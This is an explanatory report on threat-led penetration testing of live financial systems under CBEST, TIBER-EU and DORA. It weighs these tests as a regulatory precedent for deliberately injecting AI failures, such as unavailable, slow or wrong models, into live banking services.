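# Threat-led penetration testing of live financial systems as a precedent for injecting AI failures

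## Live attack tests, fault injection and the case for comparing them

Threat-led penetration testing (TLPT) is a covert, controlled attack on a financial firm's live systems, in which hired testers copy the methods of attackers who could plausibly target that firm. The Bank of England has overseen such tests in the UK since 2014 under a programme called CBEST. In the European Union, the tests follow a framework called TIBER-EU, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation on technology risk in finance, has required selected firms to undergo them since January 2025. The tested systems serve real customers and carry real transactions, and a tester's mistake could bring one down, a risk that authorities accept and try to manage.

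Banks and insurers now use artificial intelligence in many of their services. They can test whether staff and backup arrangements would cope with an AI system that stopped or gave wrong answers by deliberately causing the failure and observing the response. The attack tests are finance's closest precedent for doing this under official supervision. The precedent is imperfect because testers who reach a payment system are not allowed to stop payments deliberately.

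### Penetration tests, threat-led tests and fault injection

An ordinary penetration test checks one system for known weaknesses, such as an unpatched server or a badly configured firewall. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) treats these tests as useful for finding technical faults, but too narrow to show how a targeted attack on a whole firm would unfold. The industry had reached the same view a decade earlier. IT Pro's *Bank of England unveils cyber security framework*, a report on the launch of CBEST, quotes Ian Glover as saying that existing penetration tests gave good assurance against traditional attacks but did not deal with sophisticated attacks on critical assets. Glover was then president of CREST, the not-for-profit body that developed accreditations for the CBEST tests.

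In a threat-led test, an outside firm called the threat intelligence provider studies who would want to attack a particular bank and how they operate, then proposes scenarios. The testers, or red team, carry out these scenarios against the people, processes and technology behind the bank's most important services. They might trick an employee over the telephone into giving up a password, use it to enter the network, and move from one machine to the next towards a critical system.

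Hardly anyone at the bank knows about the test. The blue team, made up of the staff and suppliers who defend the bank, sees only the traces the attack leaves and has to respond as it would to a real intruder. A control team of a few insiders manages the test and its risks, and a test manager from the authority follows it and checks that it meets the rules. The ECB describes the result as an insight into strengths and weaknesses that the bank can use to improve, and there is no pass or fail grade.

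DORA's term for these services is "critical or important function", meaning a function whose failure would materially harm a firm's finances, services or compliance. The UK rules use the term "important business service".

Fault injection comes from engineering and needs no adversary. An engineer deliberately causes a fault in a system, for instance by switching off a server or delaying messages between two programs, and observes how the rest of the system and its operators respond. The engineer normally has full access from the start, so there is no break-in to simulate. A red team tests how far an intruder could get and who would notice, whereas an engineer injecting a fault takes the failure as given and studies what happens next.

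AI failure injection is fault injection in which testers make an AI component unavailable, slow or wrong. The fallback is the manual process, simpler model or second supplier that takes over when the component fails.

Both practices expose people to an event they did not expect and record how they respond. In an attack test, the blue team responds to an intrusion, usually while the bank's services run normally, whereas staff in a fault injection test may have to keep a service running after part of it has failed.

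### CBEST, TIBER-EU and DORA

Andrew Gracie, then the Bank of England's executive director of resolution, announced CBEST as a way to combine the best available threat intelligence, from government and elsewhere, with live tests fitted to each firm's business. IT Pro quoted him as saying the results would give "a direct readout on a firm's capability to withstand cyber attacks". He had in mind the attacks most likely to damage financial stability, so the authorities' interest went beyond the security of any one bank from the beginning.

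CBEST is a supervisory programme that the Bank of England runs with the Prudential Regulation Authority, its arm for supervising banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers and markets. CBEST covers systemically important firms and financial market infrastructures (the payment systems and clearing houses that other firms depend on). In a review of test findings for CBEST's tenth anniversary, the Bank promised that threat-led testing would remain a core element of the regulators' approach.

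TIBER-EU, short for Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming, followed in May 2018. The Eurosystem, which consists of the ECB and the national central banks of the euro area, owns the framework. Each country that adopts it issues its own version, such as TIBER-NL or TIBER-DE, and keeps to a set of mandatory requirements so that authorities elsewhere can rely on the results. Authorities can choose whether to adopt TIBER-EU, and those that do decide which firms to invite and which to oblige to take part. A country could also extend the framework beyond finance, for example to telecommunications or utilities.

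The EU turned this practice into law with DORA, a regulation that dates from December 2022 and has applied since January 2025. It makes threat-led tests mandatory for the financial firms that authorities identify. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. The European Commission adopted it on 13 February 2025 and published it in the Official Journal on 18 June, five months after the duty to test began to apply.

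The Commission also says that, because the tests are complex and risky, only firms for which they are justified should undergo them. An authority may exempt even a bank that meets the size criteria if its overall risk profile does not warrant a test.

TIBER-EU remains in use alongside DORA. The European Commission modelled the delegated regulation on the framework, including its division of roles, and the Eurosystem revised the framework in January 2025 to match the law. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025) lists the changes, which include strict deadlines for each document, the renaming of the "white team" as the "control team", and a compulsory purple-teaming stage, in which testers and defenders work together openly.

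DORA and the delegated regulation determine which firms must undergo a test and what it must contain, while TIBER-EU explains how to carry it out. A firm that completes a TIBER-EU test also satisfies DORA, provided it meets the formal requirements of its own authority. The authority can then issue an attestation, which states that the test met the requirements and can be relied on by authorities in other member states. CBEST is not part of this system, but the UK regulators take part in cross-border tests and align their technical methods with those of regulators abroad.

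### AI in financial firms, and how it can fail

The newest official figures for the UK come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey with the FCA. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86% of the survey's 196 respondents said they used AI. The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), put the share at 75%, up from 58% in 2022. The rise since 2024 should be read with care because the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed.

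The share is even higher in the euro area. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the banks under its supervision use AI and 85% use generative AI. The banks use AI for fraud detection, credit assessment, document analysis and customer services.

Adoption rates of this kind reveal little about dependence. A bank that uses AI only to summarise documents counts the same as one that decides with it which payments to block. The more detailed UK results, most of which rest on 105 fuller responses, come closer to the point:

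- Outside suppliers provided 39% of reported AI systems, but 53% of those that firms rated highly material. For highly material systems from suppliers, 81% of respondents relied on the vendor's assurances and on contract terms, as Legal 500 reports.
- The ten largest users accounted for 62% of all highly material systems, and the three largest providers of AI models for 54% of reported relationships with such providers. These figures appear in Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).
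- 80% had deployed AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, yet only 2% gave them broad autonomy. Mostly the agents support decisions that humans make and execute.

An AI failure with serious consequences would therefore probably happen at a large firm, in a system the firm did not build, with a human involved in the process. Much of the purpose of a live test would be to find out whether that person would notice the failure.

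An AI component can fail by becoming unavailable. In June 2026 a US export-control directive on two advanced models led their provider to suspend access, and Europe abruptly lost both. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* reports this from a speech by Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president. Access to one model returned weeks later, while the other stayed open only to organisations that the US administration had vetted. Lagarde was concerned about Europe's reliance on a few foreign models, and the article mentions no bank whose service broke down. Still, any firm using one of those models in an important process would have needed its fallback the same day.

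An AI model can also slow down. For example, a fraud model that normally scores a card payment in a fraction of a second might begin to take ten seconds. The payment system must then wait, decline the payment or let it through unscored, and each option has drawbacks. Monitoring that checks only whether the model is running may not raise an alarm.

An AI component can also fail by giving wrong answers on time and in the right format. A model that screens transfers, for example, might start to rate suspicious ones as harmless. Nothing has visibly broken, so the fallback stays idle until a person or an automatic check spots the error. UK firms listed inaccurate output from generative AI among their main perceived risks. However, they reported controls on data before deployment more often than monitoring afterwards, which would be needed to detect this kind of error.

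### The argument from precedent

Someone who wants authorities to permit AI failure injection in live financial services can appeal to what they already permit. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Authorities already accept deliberate risk to live critical systems.
2. They accept it because copies of those systems do not show how people and processes respond.
3. The controls around the tests keep the risk acceptable.
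4. AI failures raise the same need to see people and processes respond in live service.
5. The same controls would contain the risk of an injected AI failure.

If all five hold, an authority that approves of attack tests has no good reason to reject AI failure injection under similar arrangements. This argument from consistency would not persuade a reader who thinks the attack tests are a mistake, and it does not show that AI failure tests should be compulsory.

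Premise 1 has the strongest support. Both the ECB and the European Commission acknowledge that a test can cause a denial of service, a system crash, damage to critical systems, or the loss or disclosure of data. The dispute is over what "deliberate risk" covers. Authorities knowingly accept the chance that a test will break something, which is different from letting someone break it on purpose, as injecting a failure does. A defender of the argument has to show that this difference matters less than it seems.

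The reason given in premise 2 is partly a reconstruction. The Bank of England says CBEST uses live production systems to make testing "as accurate as possible" in assessing how firms detect and respond to attacks. In defence of secrecy, the European Commission adds that security staff who knew of a test would be more alert than usual and so distort its outcome. Both remarks concern human behaviour under real conditions and fit the premise well, but neither is a finding that copies fail to reveal that behaviour. Accuracy could also be technical, since a copy seldom matches the original in every setting and connection. If that were the main reason for testing live, the case would apply less easily to AI failures, because a firm might learn how its staff cope from a well-run exercise away from real customers.

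Premise 3 is a claim about the record of past tests. Strict rules for testers and constant risk management show what authorities intend, but not how often tests have caused harm anyway. Firms and authorities have reasons to keep quiet about such harm.

The official position on premise 4 is divided. The FCA expects firms to stress-test their AI systems, maintain fallback options and understand how far they rely on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The FCA also wants firms' incident reports to include significant AI failures and near-misses. These expectations clearly support the need to know whether fallbacks work, but they leave open whether anyone must test them in live service.

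The Bank of England has used other methods to study AI risks. CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* reports that in April 2026 the Bank told Parliament it was examining them through scenario analysis and simulation, with a focus on "herding", where many AI traders sell at once. The Bank's 2027 operational resilience stress test will also include advanced AI, but Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes the subject as sophisticated cyber incidents and the disruption they cause. In that test AI is a source of threats to the firm, whereas failure injection concerns the AI that the firm itself relies on.

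Premise 5 is the most contested. The existing controls let a small group watch an intruder and call a halt, after which the intruder does no further damage. But a wrong answer may already have reached a customer by the time anyone intervenes. Switching the correct model back on ends the fault but does not reverse the loans refused or the transfers released in the meantime. However, an engineer who injects a fault can set its size and duration in advance and limit it to a few cases, while a red team has to work through systems it does not fully know. An injected failure could therefore be easier to contain than an attack, at least where a person or a second check reviews the AI component's output before it takes effect.

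## How a test runs and what the authority decides

A DORA test can take well over a year from the first letter to the last document, but the attack itself lasts only about three months. The bank spends most of the remaining time agreeing with the authority on what the testers will attempt and, after the attack, working out with the testers what happened. The authority approves the main documents, but the bank manages the test and remains responsible for it throughout.

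### Which firms must undergo a test

The European Commission set the criteria in the delegated regulation. Unless an authority exempts them, the following firms have to undergo tests:

- banks that authorities have designated as systemically important, globally or nationally, and banks that are part of such institutions
- payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion of transactions in each of the two previous calendar years
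- electronic money institutions above the same figure, or with more than €40 billion of electronic money outstanding
- all central counterparties, which stand between buyer and seller and guarantee trades, and all central securities depositories, which record who owns securities
- electronic trading venues with the largest national market share in any of several types of instrument, or with more than 5% of EU turnover in some of them
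- insurers that exceed a set of minimum figures, including €1.5 billion in gross written premiums, and also at least one much higher figure, such as €3 billion in premiums

An authority can exempt a firm on this list when the firm's effect on the sector, the concerns for financial stability or its technology risk do not justify a test. To decide, the authority considers how closely the firm is connected to others, whether competitors could take over its services, how complex its systems are and how well it detects and handles incidents. The authority can also use these factors to add a firm that is not on the list. The Commission mentions crypto-asset providers as newcomers whose importance may grow.

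The Commission does not specify whether weak defences count for or against a test. The ECB designed TIBER-EU for firms whose management of technology is already fairly mature. This makes practical sense, because a bank with unpatched servers would learn little from a costly attack that succeeds on the first day, and an ordinary penetration test would find the same weaknesses for less money.

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest euro area banks and is also their testing authority. Its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains how it applies the rules to them. These banks must undergo a test at least every three years, although the ECB can change the interval, and it updates its list of banks annually. A bank may volunteer for an extra TIBER-EU test with a national authority, but this does not postpone the compulsory one.

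### A calendar from notification to attestation

The table follows a hypothetical bank notified on 1 September 2025. The bank uses all the time it is allowed, and the attack lasts the minimum of twelve weeks. The regulation sets no deadline for the authority's approvals or for writing the attack plan, so the example assumes two weeks for each.

| Step | Time allowed | Example date | Role of the authority |
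|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | – | 1 September 2025 | Starts the test |
| Initiation papers | 3 months from notification | 1 December 2025 | Validates them |
| Scope document | 6 months from notification | 1 March 2026 | Approves it |
| Threat intelligence report | About 4 weeks, going by past tests | 12 April 2026 | Approves it |
| Start of the attack | No deadline | 24 May 2026 | Approves the attack plan first |
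| End of the attack | At least 12 weeks after the start | 16 August 2026 | Agrees the end with the other parties |
| Testers' report | 4 weeks from the end of the attack | 13 September 2026 | Checks its contents |
| Defenders' report, replay and purple teaming | 10 weeks from the end of the attack | 25 October 2026 | Checks the report's contents |
| Summary and remediation plan | 8 weeks from the authority's notice that both reports are complete | 3 January 2027 | Approves the summary, receives the plan |
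| Attestation | No deadline | Later in 2027 | Issues or refuses it |

The European Central Bank's guide does not give the number of tests begun or completed. Any completed DORA tests are probably recent, because the delegated regulation entered into force on 8 July 2025. On the assumptions above, a bank notified that day would submit its last documents in mid-November 2026. A bank could hold an attestation by early October 2026 only if it moved faster than the deadlines require or started before the detailed rules took effect.

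### Agreeing on what to attack

The ECB first writes to a large bank to say that it is on the list, and the bank names a single contact person so that later messages reach as few people as possible. The ECB then sends a second letter to start the test and introduce the test manager.

The bank's initiation papers consist of a project charter, the control team lead's contact details, the communication channels, a code name and a statement of whether the bank wants to use its own testers. Once the authority has validated these papers, the bank forms the rest of the control team. The authority also checks the team's membership, including any later changes.

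In the scope document, the bank proposes which functions the testers will target. It must list all its critical or important functions and give reasons for leaving any out. The European Commission asks firms to consider how far other firms depend on a function and how easily another provider could replace it, and also mentions a function's symbolic or political status. For each function in scope, the bank names the systems behind it, any outside suppliers of those systems and some provisional flags. It also marks whether each flag concerns the confidentiality, integrity, authenticity or availability of the system. For a payment system, one flag might be the ability to change a payment file before it leaves the bank.

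Both the bank's management body and the authority must approve the scope. The authority approves it if the scope document is complete and would lead to an appropriate and effective test, so it can reject a scope that leaves out the bank's payment system without a good reason.

The control team chooses the threat intelligence provider and the testers, but it may not sign a contract if the authority considers them unqualified. An external red team needs a manager with five years' experience and at least two more testers with two years each. Between them, its members must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. In exceptional circumstances, a bank may hire people who fall short of these standards if it mitigates the added risk and records how. The bank must also consult the test managers on its risk assessment before testing begins.

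The threat intelligence provider must always come from outside the firm. Some firms may use their own staff as testers if the authority agrees, but they must hire external testers for every third test. A mixed team counts as internal for this purpose. Internal testers must have worked for the firm or its group's technology provider for at least twelve months. Under TIBER-EU, they also must not belong to the team that would respond to an incident. The largest euro area banks must always use external testers.

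The ECB prefers outside testers because they bring a fresh view and up-to-date skills, whereas a bank's own testers know in advance what its defences can detect. That knowledge would be an advantage when injecting AI failures, because a mistake in handling the model could affect customers. The rule for large banks would therefore need adjusting, perhaps so that the bank's engineers cause the failure and outsiders observe it.

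Once the scope is settled, the threat intelligence provider looks for leaked passwords, exposed servers and details that employees have posted online. It then proposes scenarios, and the control team lead selects at least three, one of which need not be based on a known threat. The report must include at least one scenario each for attacks that compromise the availability of a service, the integrity of data and confidentiality.

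The testers turn the scenarios into an attack plan. It sets out the permitted and forbidden techniques, the expected route to each flag and the leg-ups the control team could provide if the testers get stuck. The control team and the authority must both approve it. If the bank later wants to change the targets, flags or timetable, the control team lead and the test managers must agree to the change.

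### The attack and the reports

During the attack, the testers may run the scenarios one after another or at the same time. They report their progress to the control team and the test managers at least once a week.

Testers cannot spend months on a single step, as real attackers can. If they fail to get past the bank's outer defences, the control team may give them an ordinary employee's account to test the controls inside. The attack plan describes such leg-ups in advance, and the test managers must agree to any new one.

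The control team lead may suspend the test if it threatens to cause serious disruption. The bank can have testers and defenders work together only if the test cannot continue any other way and the authority approves beforehand. The time they spend working together counts towards the twelve weeks. The control team, the testers, the threat intelligence provider and the test managers decide together when the attack has ended.

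The control team lead waits until then to tell the blue team that the intruders were testers. The testers write up the routes they tried, the flags they reached and the help they received. The blue team goes through the same attack step by step, noting which actions it detected and finding the matching log entries. The two teams compare their accounts in a replay, then hold a purple-teaming exercise, in which they can return to the live systems and try a scenario that the testers did not finish.

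The bank summarizes all this for the authority and draws up a remediation plan. For each weakness, the plan must give the root cause, the proposed repair, the people responsible for it and the risk of not making it.

For the largest banks, the European Central Bank sets out in a table who is responsible, accountable, consulted or informed at each step of a test. The bank's management body is accountable for the safe and proper conduct of the test, and the control team runs it. The test manager approves the scope and the attack plan but is not accountable for how the test is run, its results or the repairs that follow. If authorities copied this arrangement for AI failures, a bank would remain responsible for any harm to its customers from a failure that the authority had approved.

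### Attestation without a grade

The ECB does not give a pass or fail, mainly because it wants the test to be a learning experience. A grade would also be hard to interpret, because testers might reach a flag on their own or only after three leg-ups, and a bank that chose a difficult scope would look worse than one that chose an easy one.

The attestation therefore certifies how the test ran. The European Commission requires it to state the dates, the functions in scope, which of those were not tested, whether internal testers took part, the number of days of active attack and the documents the authority examined. It does not have to state how many flags the testers reached. A bank can receive an attestation even if its defenders noticed nothing for twelve weeks, but the authority can refuse one if somebody warned the defenders, even if they repelled every attack.

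Under TIBER-EU, the test manager can invalidate a test for several reasons, according to the ECB:

- The threat intelligence provider or the testers fail to do their job as the framework requires.
- The bank, the testers or the threat intelligence provider compromise the test, whether on purpose or through gross negligence.
- There are strong signs of foul play by anyone involved.
- The quality, safety or secrecy of the test has suffered.

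The test manager first warns the control team lead so that the bank can correct the problem. If a large bank does not correct it, the manager informs the ECB's central testing team, which can end the test and require the bank to repeat it. The bank may also continue the test for its own benefit, without an attestation.

A valid attestation matters most to a firm that operates in several countries. When its home authority announces a test, authorities in the other member states concerned have 20 working days to ask to observe or to assign their own test manager. The home authority normally leads and may limit the number of authorities taking part. Observers receive the scope document, the summary, the remediation plan and the attestation. Companies in one group that share systems can undergo a joint test, and DORA allows pooled tests of a shared outside supplier.

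### Test managers and supervisors

The European Commission strongly encourages authorities to keep test managers from supervising the same bank while its test is under way, unless staffing or expertise makes this difficult. It wants the test to remain a learning experience and stay confidential. Supervisors also decide, among other things, how much capital a bank must hold and whether its managers are doing their jobs. A bank might be reluctant to include its weakest system in the test, or to speak frankly at the weekly meeting, if it thought the test manager would soon use its answers against it.

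This separation is optional and partial. In the European Central Bank's arrangement, the team that supervises a bank gives its opinion before the bank goes on the list and again before the test manager approves the scope. It has no listed role during the attack. At the end, it receives the results and the remediation plan, assesses them and follows up on the repairs as part of its ordinary supervision.

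The bank knows from the beginning that its supervisors will receive the findings. The separation only keeps them from watching each defence fail as it happens, so any gain in frankness is probably modest. But the supervisors receive the findings with an account of the causes and a plan for the repairs, which is a better basis for a decision than a half-finished attack.

### How CBEST differs

CBEST follows much the same sequence, but the UK regulators play a larger part in choosing what to test and in overseeing the repairs. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the web edition of its 2024 guide, lists three occasions for a test. The regulators may request one as part of regular supervision, a firm may ask for one, or the regulators may want one after an incident to check that the firm's repairs work. The guide sets no size thresholds like the EU's and no fixed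 interval between tests.

The Bank of England's *CBEST implementation guide* gives approximate lengths for the phases, shown here beside the EU periods.

| Phase | DORA | CBEST |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Up to 6 months to submit the scope | About 6 weeks |
| Threat intelligence | About 4 weeks | About 10 weeks |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks | About 14 weeks, including planning and review |
| Closure | Up to 10 weeks for the reports and replay, then up to 8 for the summary and remediation plan | About 4 weeks |

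The Bank's figures add up to 34 weeks, but it reports that a CBEST test takes nine to twelve months on average. It says the timing depends on how quickly a firm can hire its providers and whether they are available.

In the initiation phase, the firm has 40 working days from receiving the notification to contact its supervisors. The regulator identifies the important business services for the test, whereas under DORA the firm proposes them first. The firm then proposes the systems behind those services, and it agrees with the regulator on what the testers will try to do to those systems. The firm may only hire companies that the Bank has accredited, so it cannot use internal testers.

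The threat intelligence phase ends with a three-hour workshop. The regulator receives the draft reports at least a week in advance, and the provider must take the regulator's comments into account before completing them. The testers also present their draft attack plan at the workshop. The firm accepts the final plan and informs the regulator, whereas under DORA the authority must approve the plan before the attack can begin.

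In CBEST, the testers generally deliver a draft report within two weeks of the attack, half the time that DORA allows. The outside providers also score the firm's threat intelligence and its ability to detect and respond to attacks. The firm first assesses its own intelligence work, but the provider challenges the scores, and the firm cannot vet the results before the regulator receives them. CBEST has no pass or fail either, but these scores are closer to a grade than anything in a DORA attestation. At the review workshop, the testers also say how much further they think they could have got with more time.

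In the closure phase, the regulator discusses the remediation plan with the firm and follows the repairs for six to twelve months, or longer if necessary. A CBEST regulatory team includes both supervisors and cyber specialists from the start, so the supervisors do not have to wait for a handover. The UK regulators evidently do not think that having supervisors present seriously hinders learning. It is hard to tell from rules and guides alone whether firms are more guarded as a result.

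The regulators publish common weaknesses in an anonymised report, so the findings also reach firms that have not been tested. The most recent report is dated 21 January 2026 and adds no new regulatory expectations, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish joint 2025 CBEST thematic report* (2026).

The guide does not provide for an attestation, and a cross-border test must meet CBEST's minimum criteria for the UK regulators to recognise it.

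### Who could judge an AI failure plan

Suppose a bank wanted to make the AI model behind its online loans slightly too generous for one afternoon to see whether anyone noticed. Under rules like DORA's, a test manager would have to decide whether the plan was complete and would produce an effective test.

The ECB asks that test managers have cyber expertise and experience in the relevant sector and in project management. The European Commission adds that they should be able to give advice and challenge the testers' proposals. Someone with these skills could judge whether the right people were on the control team, whether the test would stay secret and who could stop it. The skills would be less useful for judging the injected AI failure.

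One difficulty is that chance variation can hide an injected error. If the bank normally approves 60% of 200 applications in an afternoon, chance alone can move that figure by about seven percentage points either way. Nobody could fairly blame the staff for missing an injected error that raised approvals by three points. A much larger error would be easy to spot, but the bank might learn little from it about the gradual failures it has most reason to fear. The test manager would need to recognise both problems in a plan and ask for a different size of error, a longer test or another measure of success.

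The manager would also need to know how such models go wrong in practice. An error that affects all applicants equally may be easy to program, but a real fault may affect only some of them, as when a faulty data feed distorts the income of the self-employed. Someone who understands lending would also have to judge whether the bank could withdraw a loan it had wrongly offered, what it would owe the customer, and whether its loan officers could handle the applications if the model had to be switched off.

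Neither the EU rules nor the CBEST guide requires the authority's staff to have experience with AI models, though they may still have it. TIBER-EU allows test managers to call on other specialists, and the European Central Bank has placed its central testing team in the directorate that also inspects banks' internal models, which are statistical models for calculating how much capital a bank needs. These inspectors should know how to question a model's data and error rates, but they may know less about what happens in the minutes after a model fails in a live service.

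Few people are likely to have both kinds of knowledge, which could make it harder to keep testing and supervision separate. The specialist best able to assess a bank's failure plan may already review its AI systems as a supervisor. The Commission's exception for a lack of expertise would allow that person to take part. The problem would not arise under CBEST, because its teams already combine the two roles.

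A UK parliamentary committee has recommended that the Bank of England and the FCA carry out AI-specific stress tests (Slaughter and May, *Financial Regulation Weekly Bulletin*, 2026). The recommendation is evidence of political demand, but not of the regulators' ability to approve live failures. They could meet it with the kind of scenario analysis the Bank already uses, without deciding whether a particular model should give wrong answers to real customers.

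The authority could require the bank to hire an independent AI specialist to review the plan, much as DORA requires an outside threat intelligence provider. The authority's own staff would not need to know how to design the failure, just as test managers today don't need to know how to break into a bank. But someone on the staff would need to be able to question the specialist's answers, because the authority would have to decide whether to approve the plan.

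## What testers may do to a live system

Testers may break into a bank's live payment system and take over the login accounts of the people who run it, but they may not deliberately stop the payments. The bank must also take precautions before, during and after the simulated attack to keep it from causing a real incident. These precautions depend on one another. For example, halting an attack helps less if nobody has checked that the bank can restore a damaged system.

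### Precautions before the attack

The control team assesses the risks during the preparation phase and reviews them throughout the test. Under Article 5 of the delegated regulation, the team must consider risks to the financial sector and financial stability as well as to the bank itself. For example, an outage at a bank that processes payments for smaller banks would also affect the smaller banks' customers.

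The European Commission expects the assessment to cover what outsiders could do with the sensitive information they see, how an incident might escalate, and whether testers could interrupt critical activities or corrupt data. It also lists harm done by the blue team. A defender who finds an intruder on a payment server may disconnect the server, which stops payments. The control team therefore includes people at the top of the chain for reporting security incidents. They can contain an excessive response and prevent a call to the police that would be mandatory in a real attack.

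If the authority considers the precautions inadequate, the control team has to review them. The Commission suggests that the bank's management body be informed of these precautions and, in particular cases, approve them.

The ECB wants the bank to check before testing begins that it has backups of every system in scope and can restore them. The check matters because even careful testers may damage a system by accident.

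Besides the experience described earlier, external testers must provide five references and hold professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. The insurance may compensate people after an accident but does not prevent one. In the UK, the Bank of England treats accreditation as a further safeguard for live systems, and one of the underlying qualifications covers managing risks to those systems. Testers also need permission for every system in scope; otherwise they could breach the Computer Misuse Act, the UK's law against hacking.

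### Control during the attack

Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), the testers set out specific risk controls for each attack scenario. Their timetable lets the control team point out clashes with the bank's own work, such as a freeze on system changes or the preparation of quarterly accounts.

Before the attack, the testers give the control team and the test manager a list of the internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints they expect to use. If the blue team reports an intruder using an address not on the list, the control team knows that the attack may be real.

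The testers then proceed stage by stage and log everything they do. The log is used for the replay, and it should also help the bank find and reverse a change that has caused trouble. The ECB also recommends daily contact with the control team, especially at critical moments.

The ECB wants testers to remain free to improvise, even with techniques that the approved plan does not mention. Such a technique could create a risk that nobody has assessed, even on an agreed target. Daily contact reduces this risk if the testers mention the technique before they use it.

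There are also limits on how the bank may help the testers. The ECB advises against leg-ups that give them a flag or switch off a security control. Such help would spoil the evidence, and a disabled control could leave the bank open to a real attacker.

### The forbidden acts

Article 7(1)(i) of the delegated regulation forbids testers and threat intelligence providers to perform or take part in the following:

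- unauthorised destruction of equipment belonging to the bank or its technology suppliers
- uncontrolled modification of their information and technology
- "intentionally compromising the continuity of critical or important functions"
- unauthorised inclusion of systems outside the agreed scope
- unauthorised disclosure of the results

The European Commission bans deliberate interruption without qualification, so on a plain reading a bank's consent would not make it permissible. By contrast, testers may destroy equipment, widen the scope or disclose results if they have authorisation, and they may modify data in a controlled way. The exception for banks that cannot find fully qualified testers does not permit any of the forbidden acts.

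The word "intentionally" excludes accidents from the ban. If a tester's scan crashes an old server and payments stop, the tester may have been careless but has not broken this rule. It is less clear whether a tester breaks the rule by expecting the crash and running the scan anyway to find a way into the network. The Commission does not define intention, so lawyers could argue either side. The control team can avoid the problem by forbidding such scans in the attack plan.

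The ban also protects functions, which are distinct from the systems that support them. Suppose two servers share a bank's payment traffic and either can carry all of it. If a tester stops one server for a minute, a system is interrupted but customers can still pay. The plan would have to allow the interruption, which might otherwise count as an uncontrolled modification, but the interruption does not obviously compromise the continuity of the function. It is a separate legal question whether the same reasoning could permit an injected AI failure.

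The ECB wants these bans written into the contracts with the testers and the threat intelligence provider, and it extends them to a bank's own staff when they act as testers. It also adds blackmail and threatening or bribing employees to the list of banned acts. Real criminals do all of these things, so passing the test does not show that a bank would withstand an attack that used a bribed administrator.

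### Flags as substitutes for harm

A flag is an objective that lets testers show what an attacker could do without causing the damage. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Guidance* (2025), the bank states what counts as reaching each flag. CBEST's term for these objectives is "compromise actions".

An attacker who wants to stop a bank's payments might steal an administrator's password, enter the payment server and shut it down. A tester could get into the server the same way, but would record that the account has the right to shut it down and leave it running. The ECB notes that testers may need to contact the control team urgently before they advance to a flag. The control team can then check whether the last step is safe, or tell the testers to stop.

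To show that they could steal customer data, testers can copy a dummy record that the bank has placed among the real ones. To show that they could divert money, they might move one euro between two of the bank's own accounts. In both cases they carry out nearly the whole attack, and nobody loses anything. An outage is harder to imitate because any interruption large enough to resemble a real one would affect customers.

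The ECB's examples do not always clearly distinguish the ability to cause harm from harm itself. Its *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Template* (2020), since replaced, gives the sample objective "Ability to initiate unauthorised credit transfer". The corresponding example in the 2025 guidance is to demonstrate the theft of funds by changing account details. Taken literally, this would require testers to steal money. The ban on uncontrolled modification suggests a narrower reading, that testers need only show that theft is possible. But a bank that copied the new wording into its scope document would do well to specify how much money may move, between which accounts, and who returns it.

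Even a well-defined flag leaves some doubt about what would have happened next. The stolen account may have had the right to shut down the payment server, but a second server might have taken over, or an employee might have reversed the command within a minute. The ECB suggests that testers include evidence on whether the bank would have detected the harmful action immediately or the action had a fair chance of succeeding. This evidence makes the finding more useful, but the finding is still a judgement about an event that did not happen.

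### An availability scenario without an outage

The compulsory availability scenario, in which an attacker disrupts a service, seems to conflict with the ban on deliberate interruption. Both requirements appear in the same regulation, and TIBER-EU repeats them.

The scenario and the ban are compatible if the scenario describes what the imagined attacker wants and the ban governs what the testers do. The ECB's scope guidance supports this reading with an example about the bank's connection to SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment messages. The objective is to "demonstrate the ability to disrupt the internal SWIFT infrastructure", and the guidance then mentions delays or outages in transactions. The testers have to show the ability, which an attacker could then use to cause the delays or outages.

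The *Scope Specification Template* from Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, requires at least one flag for every scenario. A Norwegian bank therefore cannot include an availability scenario without agreeing on what would count as proof. The *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Format* (2026) from DNB, the Dutch central bank, also has a chapter on setting flags.

Neither the ECB's scope guidance nor its guidance on the attack plan prescribes a safe technique for proving that an outage was possible. The bank and the testers have to choose one themselves when they define the flag, list the forbidden techniques and set the risk controls for the scenario. A record of the account's rights is the safest proof but also the weakest, because nobody has tried the command. The testers could instead shut down a copy of the system, which would show that the command works, although the copy may be set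 up differently from the live system. The ECB allows a bank to add test, backup and recovery systems to the scope, provided that this does not weaken the test of its critical functions.

Payments never stop during an attack test, which ends at about the point where a test of the fallback would begin. The bank therefore does not learn how quickly its staff could restore payments or whether they could process urgent ones by hand.

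### Who may halt a test

The power to halt a test lies with the bank, but the grounds differ between the frameworks.

| Source | Who may halt | Grounds | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated regulation | Control team lead may suspend the test | Exceptional circumstances that put data, assets, or the operations of the bank, its suppliers, its counterparts or the sector at risk | None for a suspension |
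| TIBER-EU, rules on risk management | Control team may order a temporary or complete halt at any time | Concern about damage, or potential damage, to a system | None |
| TIBER-EU, rules on the attack | Control team lead may suspend the test | Exceptional circumstances like those in the regulation, or the discovery of a real intruder | Consultation with the test manager |
| CBEST | Control group may order a temporary halt at any time | Concern about damage, or potential damage, to a system, or disruption to an important business service | None |

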